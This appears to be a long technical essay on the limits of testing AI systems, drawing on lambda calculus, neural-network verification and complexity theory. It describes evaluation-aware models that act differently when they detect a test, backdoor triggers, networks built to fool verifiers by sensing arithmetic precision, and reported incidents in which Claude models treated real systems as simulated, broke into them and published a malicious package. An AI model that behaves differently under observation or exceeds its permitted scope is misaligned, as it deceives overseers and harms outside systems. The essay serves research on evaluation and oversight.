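Safe = λs.λx.a x

Aware = λs.λx.s (a x) (b x)

True selects the first of two arguments and False the second, so for any request r

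Safe True r → a r  and  Aware True r → True (a r) (b r) → a r

Safe False r → a r  and  Aware False r → False (a r) (b r) → b r

A tester who always passes True could try infinitely many requests without separating the terms. With the truncations of J, each longer test excluded a few more candidates, but here longer tests of the same kind exclude none. The two Böhm trees already differ at the root, where one has a and the other has s, and a single context that passes False can reveal the difference.

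A term's reduction depends on what its context passes to it, so the term reduces in the same way whether a tester or a user built that context. Likewise, a language model with the same input and settings has the same distribution of replies, whether or not it is being tested. An evaluation-aware model is therefore still one function, and the sign of a test is part of its input. The tester's mistake is to leave out the inputs of ordinary use, whereas gaps in a test suite often concern unusual inputs.

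The remedy looks simple in the example because the sign is a separate argument that the tester can switch. In a real prompt, the sign may be spread across the wording, the file names and an implausibly convenient task, and the tester may not know which of these the model responds to.

### A Llama model trained to switch

To show that a language model can behave like the term Aware, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset. Each prompt appeared with two different system messages, the instructions that precede a user's request. The correct output was the label REFUSE if the message stated that this was an evaluation, and COMPLY if it indicated deployment. The model learned this behaviour in one pass through about 1,500 examples.

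On new prompts with the original system messages, the model gave the correct label 100% of the time in both conditions. Santos-Grueiro then reworded the messages so that they implied a test or a deployment without the familiar phrases. The results were very different:

| Reworded message implies | REFUSE | COMPLY | No valid label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A test (1,440 cases) | 458 | 0 | 982 |
| Deployment (1,440 cases) | 501 | 1 | 938 |

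Only 459 of the 2,880 outputs (15.9%) had the intended label. Santos-Grueiro subtracts this from 100% to get a "policy risk gap" of 84 percentage points, but 67 of those points come from outputs with no valid label and only 17 from outputs with the wrong one. When the model gave a valid label, it was REFUSE in 959 of 960 cases, whatever the message implied. The model had learned to respond to particular phrases and showed almost no sign of having learned what a test is.

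Santos-Grueiro presents the experiment as a proof that such a model exists, not as a measurement of safety or deception. The outputs were labels instead of real refusals, and the signal was far more explicit than one would expect in practice. Santos-Grueiro also accepts that benchmarks give valid estimates of behaviour within their own regime, and that the theorem might not apply to a sufficiently restricted class of models.

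Ordinary fine-tuning produced this model with little data. Santos-Grueiro uses this result to answer the objection that training favours simple solutions and would rarely produce a model that switches. The result shows that such models can be easy to train, but here the training examples directly rewarded switching. How often models learn to switch without such examples still has to be measured.

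### How often models recognise tests

Researchers can ask a model whether a conversation is a test, search its written reasoning for remarks about tests, or examine its internal activations if they have the weights. Asking measures whether the model can recognise a test, which it may or may not do when nobody asks.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 12 models could tell 413 test transcripts from 333 transcripts of real use. After each transcript, the model answered up to five questions, such as whether the exchange seemed to serve a practical task or to measure performance. The transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. Each model's result was the probability that a random test transcript scored higher than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. Results ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for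 Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best.

The models' scores partly depend on features unrelated to testing. In a separate experiment by Li and colleagues, every model rated real conversations as more lifelike when a Claude model had written the replies. Which model wrote the replies accounted for 11% of the variation in the scores. The questions may also prompt a model to consider testing when it otherwise wouldn't, and a model could answer them dishonestly.

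Models' written reasoning gives more direct evidence of whether they recognise tests without being asked. According to Li and colleagues, the evaluator Apollo Research found in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet remarked on being tested in up to a third of certain runs. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate rose from 20% to 80% during training. In 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models.

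A low rate of such remarks is harder to interpret. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the rate in safety tests with the rate in real traffic, and warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found almost no remarks about tests in most of the open-weight models it surveyed. Anthropic also looked at the internal values of Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the results, the model privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests. Anthropic later found that Mythos 5.1 was unusually able to control what its written reasoning contains, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

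### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model could recognise every test and still behave the same way. Measuring how recognition affects behaviour requires keeping the task fixed and changing only the signs of a test, as *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) proposes. This means switching s while keeping x the same.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) studied a model that researchers had trained to output a marker during evaluations. Telling the model in the system prompt that the scenario was not an evaluation reduced the marker almost to zero. Telling it that it was in deployment had much less effect, possibly because a deployed model can also be evaluated.

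*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on the FAR.AI website, describes an experiment from the Sonnet 4.5 system card on a model without such training. When researchers suppressed internal features associated with fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests less often and behaved badly more often. This suggests that recognising tests had made the model look safer than it was, although suppressing features can also disturb a model in other ways. In work summarised by Bharadwaj, the interpretability company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute similarly found that newer open-weight models mention tests more often and that this inflates their measured safety.

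The direction of the effect also depends on what the model takes the test to be about. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* studied Qwen3-32B on a set of safety prompts. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated a request as a test of instruction-following than when it treated the request as a test of its limits. A single average across the prompts could hide both effects. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) concludes more broadly that there is no reliable one-to-one mapping between how a model represents its situation, what it writes about that situation and what it does.

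### Real systems that models treated as simulations

In September 2026 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which describes the reverse mistake of treating real systems as part of a test. In four incidents, Claude models were working on capture-the-flag exercises, in which the task is to break into a target machine and retrieve a secret. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open, and they broke into real systems.

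Claude Mythos 5 went furthest, publishing a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Throughout, the model mostly described the internet as simulated in its reasoning. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched the fictional target's.

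In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gave a first account of three of the incidents. At the time, Anthropic thought the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. In September it withdrew this explanation as too strong, because the explanation relied on what the models had written about their beliefs.

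The later analysis presented each tool output from the incident in isolation to separate copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged that 79% of these outputs came from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly treated new evidence as real at only 1% of its steps. So the model could recognise evidence that the systems were real, but the preceding context changed how it interpreted that evidence.

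Anthropic also varied part of the context directly by editing the transcript and letting the model continue from there. Stronger evidence of a real system, added just before Mythos 5 committed to uploading the package, raised the share of runs that acknowledged the system might be real from about 11% to 88%. The share that acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. When Anthropic added a line stating outright that the host was on the public internet, no run uploaded the package by the original route, though 22% looked for a simulated way to upload it.

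Opus 4.7 had already recognised that the company was real, and further evidence of this barely changed how often it acted against the target (67%, compared with 69% without it). A banner forbidding access reduced the rate to 23%, and a note from the operator reduced it to zero. A tester who varied only the evidence that the company was real would have missed the inputs that changed this model's behaviour.

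Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed a problem this severe. They had never included a cybersecurity exercise with mixed signs of simulation and reality and no solution within the permitted scope. This is again a gap in coverage, but now the untested inputs contained a false sign of a test, and that sign did not make the models safer. (In Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a separate incident from the UK AI Security Institute's testing involves unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 when it had internet access by design.)

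Anthropic then built a simulated version of the exercise and ran it 150 times. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model treated at least part of the situation as fake. This time the model was right, so the results don't show how often the same models would harm a system they took to be real.

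### How far more realistic tests help

If tests looked exactly like real use, a model could not behave differently in them. Santos-Grueiro gives a version of this argument for tests that look almost the same. Let R be the regime, either test or deployment with equal probability. The model's action depends on R only through the signal Z, so the action cannot carry more information about R than Z does. It follows that

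V ≤ √(2 · I(Z; R))

Here V is the largest difference between test and deployment in the probability of any set of actions, and I(Z; R) is the information that the signal Z gives about the regime R. This information is 0 if the signal reveals nothing about the regime and about 0.69 if it always reveals the regime. Z has to include all of the model's input. If I(Z; R) is 0.005, the difference is guaranteed to be at most 10 percentage points. To guarantee a difference of at most one in a million, I(Z; R) would have to be below 5 × 10^−13.

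Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried to make tests this realistic at OpenAI. They took real conversations with an earlier model, removed everything after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. When they asked GPT-5.2 to classify its own transcripts, it flagged as tests at least 98.9% of the transcripts in every group of traditional tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. It flagged simulated conversations at a rate within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones. The traditional tests were often recognisable from obvious features, such as exam-style questions.

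This is a large improvement, but it does not put an upper limit on the leakage. It shows only that GPT-5.2, when asked, found little difference, and a stronger model might notice something it missed.

The forecasts are more direct evidence, because Williams and colleagues could compare them with what happened after release. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. On the subset that OpenAI's older tests also covered, it was correct 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the older tests. However, on the score chosen in advance for GPT-5.4, it did not beat a simple forecast that every rate would stay the same. Its largest error was for cases where the model used the browser as a calculator but presented this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate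 was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments.

Making tests more realistic therefore helps most with behaviour that is fairly common in ordinary conversations. Testers still need a large sample, because a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing among a million simulated ones. Old conversations also contain few of the situations that arise only when a new model has new tools.

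Models that use tools are harder to test because they can edit files or send requests that affect real systems. Williams and colleagues used a second language model to simulate the tools' responses, then asked a third to tell a real run from a simulated one. At first, this judge mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time. When the simulator also had the original conversation, the matching code, a database of past tool responses and read-only network access, this rose to 49.5%, which is close to chance. Simulated tools can thus be quite convincing, at least to that judge, and they are safer than giving an untested model access to live systems. The Anthropic incidents show what can go wrong when a model has that access.

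A developer could also make real use look more like a test. Adding the original evaluation message to every request would keep Santos-Grueiro's Llama model in its refusing mode. Making real use look like a test could make harmful actions more likely with Mythos 5, because its harmful actions came with the claim that the systems or people it was dealing with were not real.

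## How neural networks differ from lambda terms

The cases so far differ in what the tester knew in advance, which tests were possible and what the tester recorded.

| Case | Class of candidates | Tests allowed | Observation | What the suite fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two numerals | c2 and c3 | One context | True or False | The behaviour in every context |
| Identity function | All lambda terms | Any finite list of contexts | Whether a head normal form appears | Only the results in those contexts |
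| Typed term | Closed terms of the same type | Typed contexts | The normal form of the result | The behaviour |
| State machine | Machines with at most k extra states | Input sequences, with resets | Outputs | The behaviour, at a cost exponential in k |
| ReLU network with one input | Functions with at most m bends | 2m + 2 well-placed numbers | Exact outputs | The behaviour |
| Benchmark | Nobody wrote it down | 544 questions, six tries each | Right or wrong | An estimate of accuracy on those questions |
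| Model endpoint | Any source of replies | Sampled prompts | Replies | Rough agreement with a trusted copy on those prompts |
| Red-team campaign | Nobody wrote it down | Participants' attempts | Harmful detail or none | That the jailbreaks found exist |
| Hidden trigger | A safe model and models with unknown triggers | Queries that miss the trigger | Replies | Only the replies to those queries |
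| Evaluation awareness | Models that may respond to signs of a test | Prompts that contain such signs | Replies | At most the behaviour when the signs are present |

In every case where a finite test suite determines a system's behaviour, the candidates are limited by a list of two terms, a type, or a bound on the number of states or bends. Nobody has established a comparable limit for a deployed language model. However, the negative result for the identity function does not automatically apply to language models, because they are not untyped lambda terms.

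### The number of prompts

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens and every prompt is 1,000 tokens long. The number of possible prompts is

200,000^1,000 ≈ (10^5.301)^1,000 = 10^5301

The set of possible prompts is finite, whereas a lambda term has infinitely many contexts. If the model always gives the same reply to the same prompt, trying every prompt is a complete test suite for any class of candidates.

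A complete test suite exists for the model, but nobody can run it. A trillion computers, each testing a trillion prompts per second since the Big Bang, would have covered about one prompt in 10^5259. In practice, testers are therefore in much the same position as with the identity function, which has no complete suite. This changes if they know something about the model that makes most of the prompts redundant, as with the threshold functions.

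### Runs that always end, and Rice's theorem

A forward pass is the calculation that turns a prompt into scores for the next token. It takes a fixed number of operations for a given prompt length, so it always ends, and the tester never has to guess whether a run is slow or looping. The model writes a reply by repeating the forward pass, normally up to a maximum number of tokens.

An agent is different because its software can call the model repeatedly. Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, describe an agent as a loop. A transformer (the usual architecture of language models) reads the memory and decides whether to stop. If the loop continues, a transformer carries out the next step, and simple tools write the result back to memory. They prove that for every Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory, some agent of this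 kind computes the same thing. Agents as a class can therefore do whatever lambda terms can, including run forever.

By contrast, they prove that no single transformer with fixed numerical precision can do arithmetic on expressions of every length. The expressions 1+1, 1+1+1 and so on all have different answers, but as they grow, the codes for the tokens' positions start to repeat and small attention weights round to zero. The transformer is certain to fail on some expression, so correct answers on short ones would be misleading evidence about expressions in general. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that transformers with unlimited written reasoning can simulate any Turing machine, but this result assumes an idealised model of attention.

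How far Rice's theorem applies to a system depends on whether the system can run without limit. The theorem concerns properties of what a program computes, such as never giving a harmful reply. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) concludes that no algorithm can certify the safety of every sufficiently general AI over an unlimited range of inputs.

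The proof works by building a program that hides another program. Take any program M and any input i, and let D do the following:

1. Run M on i without showing the output.
2. If that run ends, give a harmful reply.

D is harmless exactly when M runs forever on i. A verifier that worked for every program would therefore decide whether any given run ends, which Alan Turing proved impossible.

The proof requires D to run M for as long as M takes, which a forward pass cannot do, so the proof does not cover forward passes. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about networks with a fixed number of layers. If the input has L bits, a verifier can check all 2^L inputs, which makes the question "decidable, though intractable". A 1,000-token prompt takes about 17,610 bits, which again gives about 10^5301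 possible inputs.

The input also needs a fixed length. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024) studies transformers that read a whole text and accept or reject it. Each run ends, but no algorithm can decide for every such transformer whether there is a text, of any length, that it accepts. The question becomes decidable if the text has a maximum length or, for a broad class of these transformers, if the arithmetic uses a fixed number of bits.

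Rice's theorem applies to agents with unlimited memory, but real agents have finite memory. An isolated agent with a gigabyte of memory is a state machine with at most 2^(8 billion) states, so an exhaustive check is possible in principle. A developer can also limit an agent's loops directly. In *λ_A* (2026), a programming language for agents, every loop has a counter that goes down by one at each repetition, and the loop must stop when the counter reaches zero.

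Gumbau Mezquita accepts that exhaustive search can verify any fixed, finite system, and compares the task to chess, which has finitely many positions but far too many to check. Against Melo and colleagues, Gumbau Mezquita objects that a system that rewrites itself could become any of infinitely many finite systems. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can decide in general whether a statement holds for all finite structures.

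This objection matters for a system that can rewrite itself without limit, but not for whether one fixed model is safe. A system that alternates forever between two verified versions remains certified, although its behaviour never stops changing. Gumbau Mezquita's further conclusion, that lasting certification is possible only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing, is therefore too strong.

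Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but a developer who can choose what to build needs only a method that works for the system they build. Melo and colleagues therefore recommend building AI systems from components with proven properties. They also suggest a filter that checks each reply and replaces any unacceptable one with a harmless default. If the filter recognises everything harmful, this one extra check per reply guarantees a harmless reply to every input. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are an imperfect filter of this kind.

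### Prompts, tools and fine-tuning as contexts

A prompt is data, whereas a lambda context is a program that can copy the term placed in it, apply it to functions or apply it to itself. Some ordinary uses of a language model come closer than others to what a lambda context can do.

In a multi-turn conversation, the tester can send the model's reply back to it, as the context (λf.f(f 5))[ ] passes a function's output back to the function, but the model still receives only text.

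Agent software comes closer, because a tool is a function that the model can call many times or never, with arguments the model writes, just as a term uses the program P in [ ]P. If a tool starts another copy of the same model, the software resembles the self-applying context (λf.ff)[ ]. Some researchers now write such software in the lambda calculus itself. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) has an operation for prompting a model, and *The Y-Combinator for LLMs* (2026) uses the combinator Y to organise repeated calls to a model. In both papers, the program is the context and the model fills the hole.

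The software around a model can greatly change the results. Qiao and colleagues gave three models 1,300 arithmetic expressions with 1 to 30 operations. Each model either answered in a single call or worked in a loop, where one call chose the next operation, another calculated it, and the software put the result back into the expression. The loop raised accuracy by 18 to 35 percentage points on expressions with 30 operations, but on short ones it sometimes did no better than the single call, or did worse. Tests of a model alone are therefore a poor guide to how well an agent built from it will perform.

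Fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on new examples, goes beyond anything a lambda context can do, because it changes the weights. Compare two networks with one unit each:

f(x) = 1·ReLU(1·x)

g(x) = 2·ReLU(0.5·x)

They give the same output for every x. Now train both to output 2 when x = 1, with one step of gradient descent on half the squared error and a step size of 0.1. Each weight increases by 0.1 times the other weight, so

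f(x) becomes 1.1·ReLU(1.1·x), and f(1) = 1.21

g(x) becomes 2.05·ReLU(0.7·x), and g(1) = 1.435

The same training step makes f and g behave differently, even though no input could distinguish them before it. Observational equivalence on prompts is therefore not enough to predict the effects of fine-tuning. A developer who tests a model and then lets customers fine-tune it has to test the fine-tuned models separately.

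### A different proof of the gap

The proof for the identity function uses the fact that replacing part of a tree with ⊥ can only turn answers into loops. A neural network has nothing like ⊥. A network with some units removed still returns numbers, which may be larger than before, smaller or the same.

For networks, the gap comes instead from the range of functions they can approximate. In *Property Testing of Computational Networks*, Czumaj and Sohler (2025) recall the standard result that feedforward networks with enough units can approximate practically any function. If the tester does not limit network size, the class therefore contains other networks that match all the tested answers but differ elsewhere.

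A single additional unit is enough. Suppose a network answers yes or no to prompts of 1,000 tokens, and its inputs indicate with 0s and 1s which token stands in each position. Choose any untested prompt p and add the unit

ReLU(s − 999)

where s is the number of positions in which the current prompt agrees with p. The unit returns 1 on p and 0 on every other prompt. A sufficiently large output weight then reverses the answer on p and changes nothing else. To rule out all such additions, the tester would have to try all 10^5301 prompts.

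If the tester knows the network's exact size, there may be no room for an extra unit. Six queries were enough to determine a network with at most two units. For a large model, a weaker argument needs no extra units. At temperature 0, a small enough change in the weights leaves every tested reply unchanged, provided none of them involved an exact tie. The same change can alter the reply to an untested prompt with a near-tie, like those that Chauvin and colleagues used. But most of these changes would just replace one plausible word with another, so we can't infer how harmful the alternatives are from the fact that the tests leave a gap.

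The architecture also excludes some alternatives. Qiao and colleagues prove that if one changes a single token before the last in a prompt of n tokens, the scores from a transformer with L layers change by at most

C · (ln n)^(L−1) / n

where C depends on the network but not on the prompt. For two layers, going from 1,000 to a million tokens reduces this bound by a factor of 500. So in long enough prompts, one early token cannot change the scores by more than a tiny amount. However, C may be so large that the bound excludes nothing at the lengths people use.

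### What training adds

The alternatives in these proofs are artificial, and one could reply that training would hardly ever produce them. Generalisation bounds make one version of this reply precise by limiting how often a function that fits its training examples can be wrong on new ones.

Take a class of K functions and n examples drawn at random from the same distribution as later inputs. A function that is wrong on more than a share ε of inputs fits all n examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^n, which is at most e^(−εn). The probability that any such function in the class fits them all is then at most K·e^(−εn). Setting this to 5% gives

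ε ≈ (ln K + 3)/n

With 95% confidence, every function in the class that fits all the examples has an error rate of at most ε. For the 1,048,577 threshold functions, ln K is about 13.9, so 1,000 random examples give a bound of 1.7%. A network with a trillion 16-bit weights can take up to 2^(16 trillion) forms, so ln K is about 11 trillion and the bound is useless with fewer than 11 trillion examples.

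Favoring some functions over others can make the bound useful again. If we give each function f a weight P(f) before seeing the examples, and the weights add up to at most 1, the same argument works with ln(1/P(f)) in place of ln K. A function with weight 2^−1000 that fits 100,000 examples has a bound of 0.7%, however many other functions the class contains. So if training tends to find functions that had a high weight, such as simple ones, we have good reason to expect the trained model to do well on new inputs of the same kind. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) warns that the gap between training error and later error can stay large for high-capacity models or for facts that appear in few examples.

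A tester can get a tighter bound by running new random tests on a finished model. The model is then a single fixed function, so K = 1 and the bound is 3/n, as in the red-team calculation. Both kinds of bound concern the average over one distribution, so they do not rule out a rare trigger and do not cover inputs from a different distribution.

Predicting what a system will do in a new situation requires an assumption about how it makes decisions. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) assumes that an AI has an internal model of cause and effect and chooses whatever this model predicts will work best. The paper also assumes that the model correctly predicts the results of each decision in the environment where people observe the AI.

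One example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. Patients come in five equally common kinds, and kinds 1 and 4 have good blood pressure. A second drug then gives everyone good blood pressure. The table compares two internal models the AI might have.

| Situation | Treatment 0 works for | Treatment 1 works for | The AI chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No second drug, either model | Kinds 3 and 4 | Kinds 1, 2 and 4 | Treatment 1 |
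| Second drug, model A | Kind 4 | Kinds 1, 3, 4 and 5 | Treatment 1 |
| Second drug, model B | Kinds 2, 3, 4 and 5 | Kinds 1 and 4 | Treatment 0 |

Both models predict the same results for patients who don't take the second drug, so no amount of observation of those patients can reveal which treatment the AI would choose for patients who do.

Bellot and colleagues also work out when an observer can exclude a choice. In the worst case for treatment 1, it fails for every patient whose blood pressure the drug changed, while treatment 0 works for all of them. Treatment 1 is still better if

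P1(good pressure, works) + P0(good pressure, fails) − 1 > 0

where P1 and P0 are the shares of patients observed under each treatment without the drug. In the example, the left-hand side is 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4, so the observer cannot exclude treatment 0. If 90% of patients already had good blood pressure and the two shares were 0.8 and 0.3, the result would be 0.1. The observer could then be certain that the AI would not choose treatment 0.

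Observation is therefore informative when the new situation was already common in the old environment. Observing the AI in several environments narrows the possibilities further. But Bellot and colleagues prove that an observer can't exclude any decision if the AI knows only that something has changed and not how. Evaluation awareness is an unfavourable case. If nearly every test contains a sign of testing, the record contains almost no conversations without one, and the left-hand side of the condition is close to −1.

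### What the code reveals

A tester who can read the source code can do more than a black-box tester, but equality of Böhm trees is still Π⁰₂-complete. Endrullis, Hendriks and Bakhshi (2018) prove this in *On the Complexity of Equivalence of Specifications of Infinite Objects* with two terms, M and N. The Böhm tree of M repeats the node λa.a forever. N produces the same nodes, but before each one it runs a chosen Turing machine on the next number, starting from 0.

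If the machine halts on every number, M and N have the same tree. If n is the first number on which it runs forever, then N applied to n copies of I never reaches a head normal form, while M applied to the same arguments does. So comparing the trees means deciding whether the machine halts on every number, which is among the hardest questions of the form "for every n, is there an m such that…?" Endrullis and colleagues conclude that no proof system can prove every true equivalence or every true difference.

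The corresponding questions about ReLU networks are decidable, because such a network has finitely many straight pieces. They are still hard. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, lists the difficulty of several:

| Question about ReLU networks | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Do two networks always give the same output? | co-NP-complete |
| Does the output stay within given limits for a range of inputs? | co-NP-complete |
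| Is there a backdoor trigger, built from a finite set of values? | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |
| Can small changes to the weights make the output unsafe? | ∃ℝ-complete |

For a co-NP-complete problem, a counterexample is easy to check, but no known method can always quickly find one or show that none exists. Finding a trigger is probably harder still, because a trigger has to work across many inputs, so even checking a proposed trigger is hard. The last question is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. It is this hard because the weights are now unknowns that multiply one another, and it stays this hard even without the ReLU.

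These results describe the worst case, and actual networks may be easier. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that verification tools still struggle with networks of more than a few million neurons. Transformers are harder. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) proves that comparing two transformers with an idealised form of attention can take memory exponential in their size. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) translates transformers into a kind of state machine, but needs tables that grow as the vocabulary size to the power 2θ, where θ is the length at which the method truncates sequences. For a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens and θ = 2, this is about 10^21.

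A tester can ask an easier question by accepting an approximate answer. Czumaj and Sohler consider networks with one hidden layer that read a string of 0s and 1s and answer 0 or 1. Deciding whether such a network always answers 0 is NP-hard. Their method picks some inputs and hidden units at random, reads the weights between them, and checks whether this small sample of the network, with a margin subtracted from its output, ever answers 1. It has two guarantees, each with high probability:

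- It accepts a network that always answers 0.
- It rejects a network that is far from doing so, meaning that one would have to change more than a fixed share of the weights to make it answer 0 on nearly all inputs.

The number of weights the method reads does not depend on the size of the network. To show the advantage over sampling outputs, Czumaj and Sohler build a network that answers 1 only if one group of inputs contains more than twice as many 1s as another group that is twice its size. If the groups have 1,000 and 2,000 inputs, fewer than one random input in 10^54 produces a 1. In networks of this design, the number of random tests needed grows exponentially with size.

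This comparison is with random inputs, though. A black-box tester who switched on one input at a time would get a 1 from any input in the smaller group. The constant is also very large, since the proof uses samples of about 480 million inputs and 49 trillion hidden units for a threshold of 10% of the weights and a 10% chance of error. The method may also accept a network with a single planted unit, since changing one weight would remove it. Czumaj and Sohler prove that the number of queries must grow almost in proportion to the number of inputs if closeness to the 0-function is measured on an unknown distribution of inputs instead of a uniform one.

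Access to the weights is therefore useful but does not guarantee that a tester can find a backdoor, as the cryptographic constructions also showed. Nor do the weights alone determine what a deployed network computes. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, point out that verification tools prove facts about a network with exact real numbers, while the deployed network rounds. For example,

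2^24 + 1 − 2^24

is 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. A network that includes this calculation can detect which precision it runs at, and use the result to switch its behaviour. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the precision or the order of operations in this way, and all the verifiers they tested wrongly certified some of them. This is a trigger in the computing environment, so a tester could miss it even after trying every prompt on different hardware.

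The verifier has to model the deployed network's arithmetic, including its rounding, so using exact arithmetic does not help. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) finds that for standard linear specifications, verification remains in NP when the network uses a fixed number of bits. Szász and colleagues expect verification to be much harder if the order of operations varies unpredictably. Ten numbers can be added two at a time in more than 34 million ways, and the guarantee would have to cover every one that the hardware might use.

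### Replacing one system with another

Programmers want to know whether two programs are equivalent partly so that they can replace one with the other. In the lambda calculus, observational equivalence makes this safe. If M and N are equivalent, then so are C[M] and C[N] for any context C, because any context around C[M] is part of a larger context around M.

Passing the same finite suite gives no such guarantee. The identity I and the truncated term J3 gave the same results in all five contexts of the earlier suite, which included [ ] I I. But if each term is first placed in the context [ ] I, the same suite gives different results for the two new terms, I I and J3 I. In [ ] I I, the first becomes I I I I, which reduces to I, and the second becomes J3 I I I, which never reaches a head normal form.

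The same can happen when a company replaces the language model in its software with another that has the same benchmark score, because the software may depend on something the benchmark does not measure. In the experiment by Qiao and colleagues, GLM4.5-air made 352 errors when it answered in one go, only 11 of them from invalid formats or replies that were cut off. In the loop it made 216 errors, 90 of them of this kind. Two models with equal arithmetic scores could therefore perform very differently in the loop if one followed the required format less reliably.

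If two models were equally likely to give any particular reply to any given prompt, a company could replace one with the other in any software that only sends prompts and reads replies. The replacement could still fail if the software depended on how quickly replies arrived, or if the company fine-tuned the model, as with the networks f and g.
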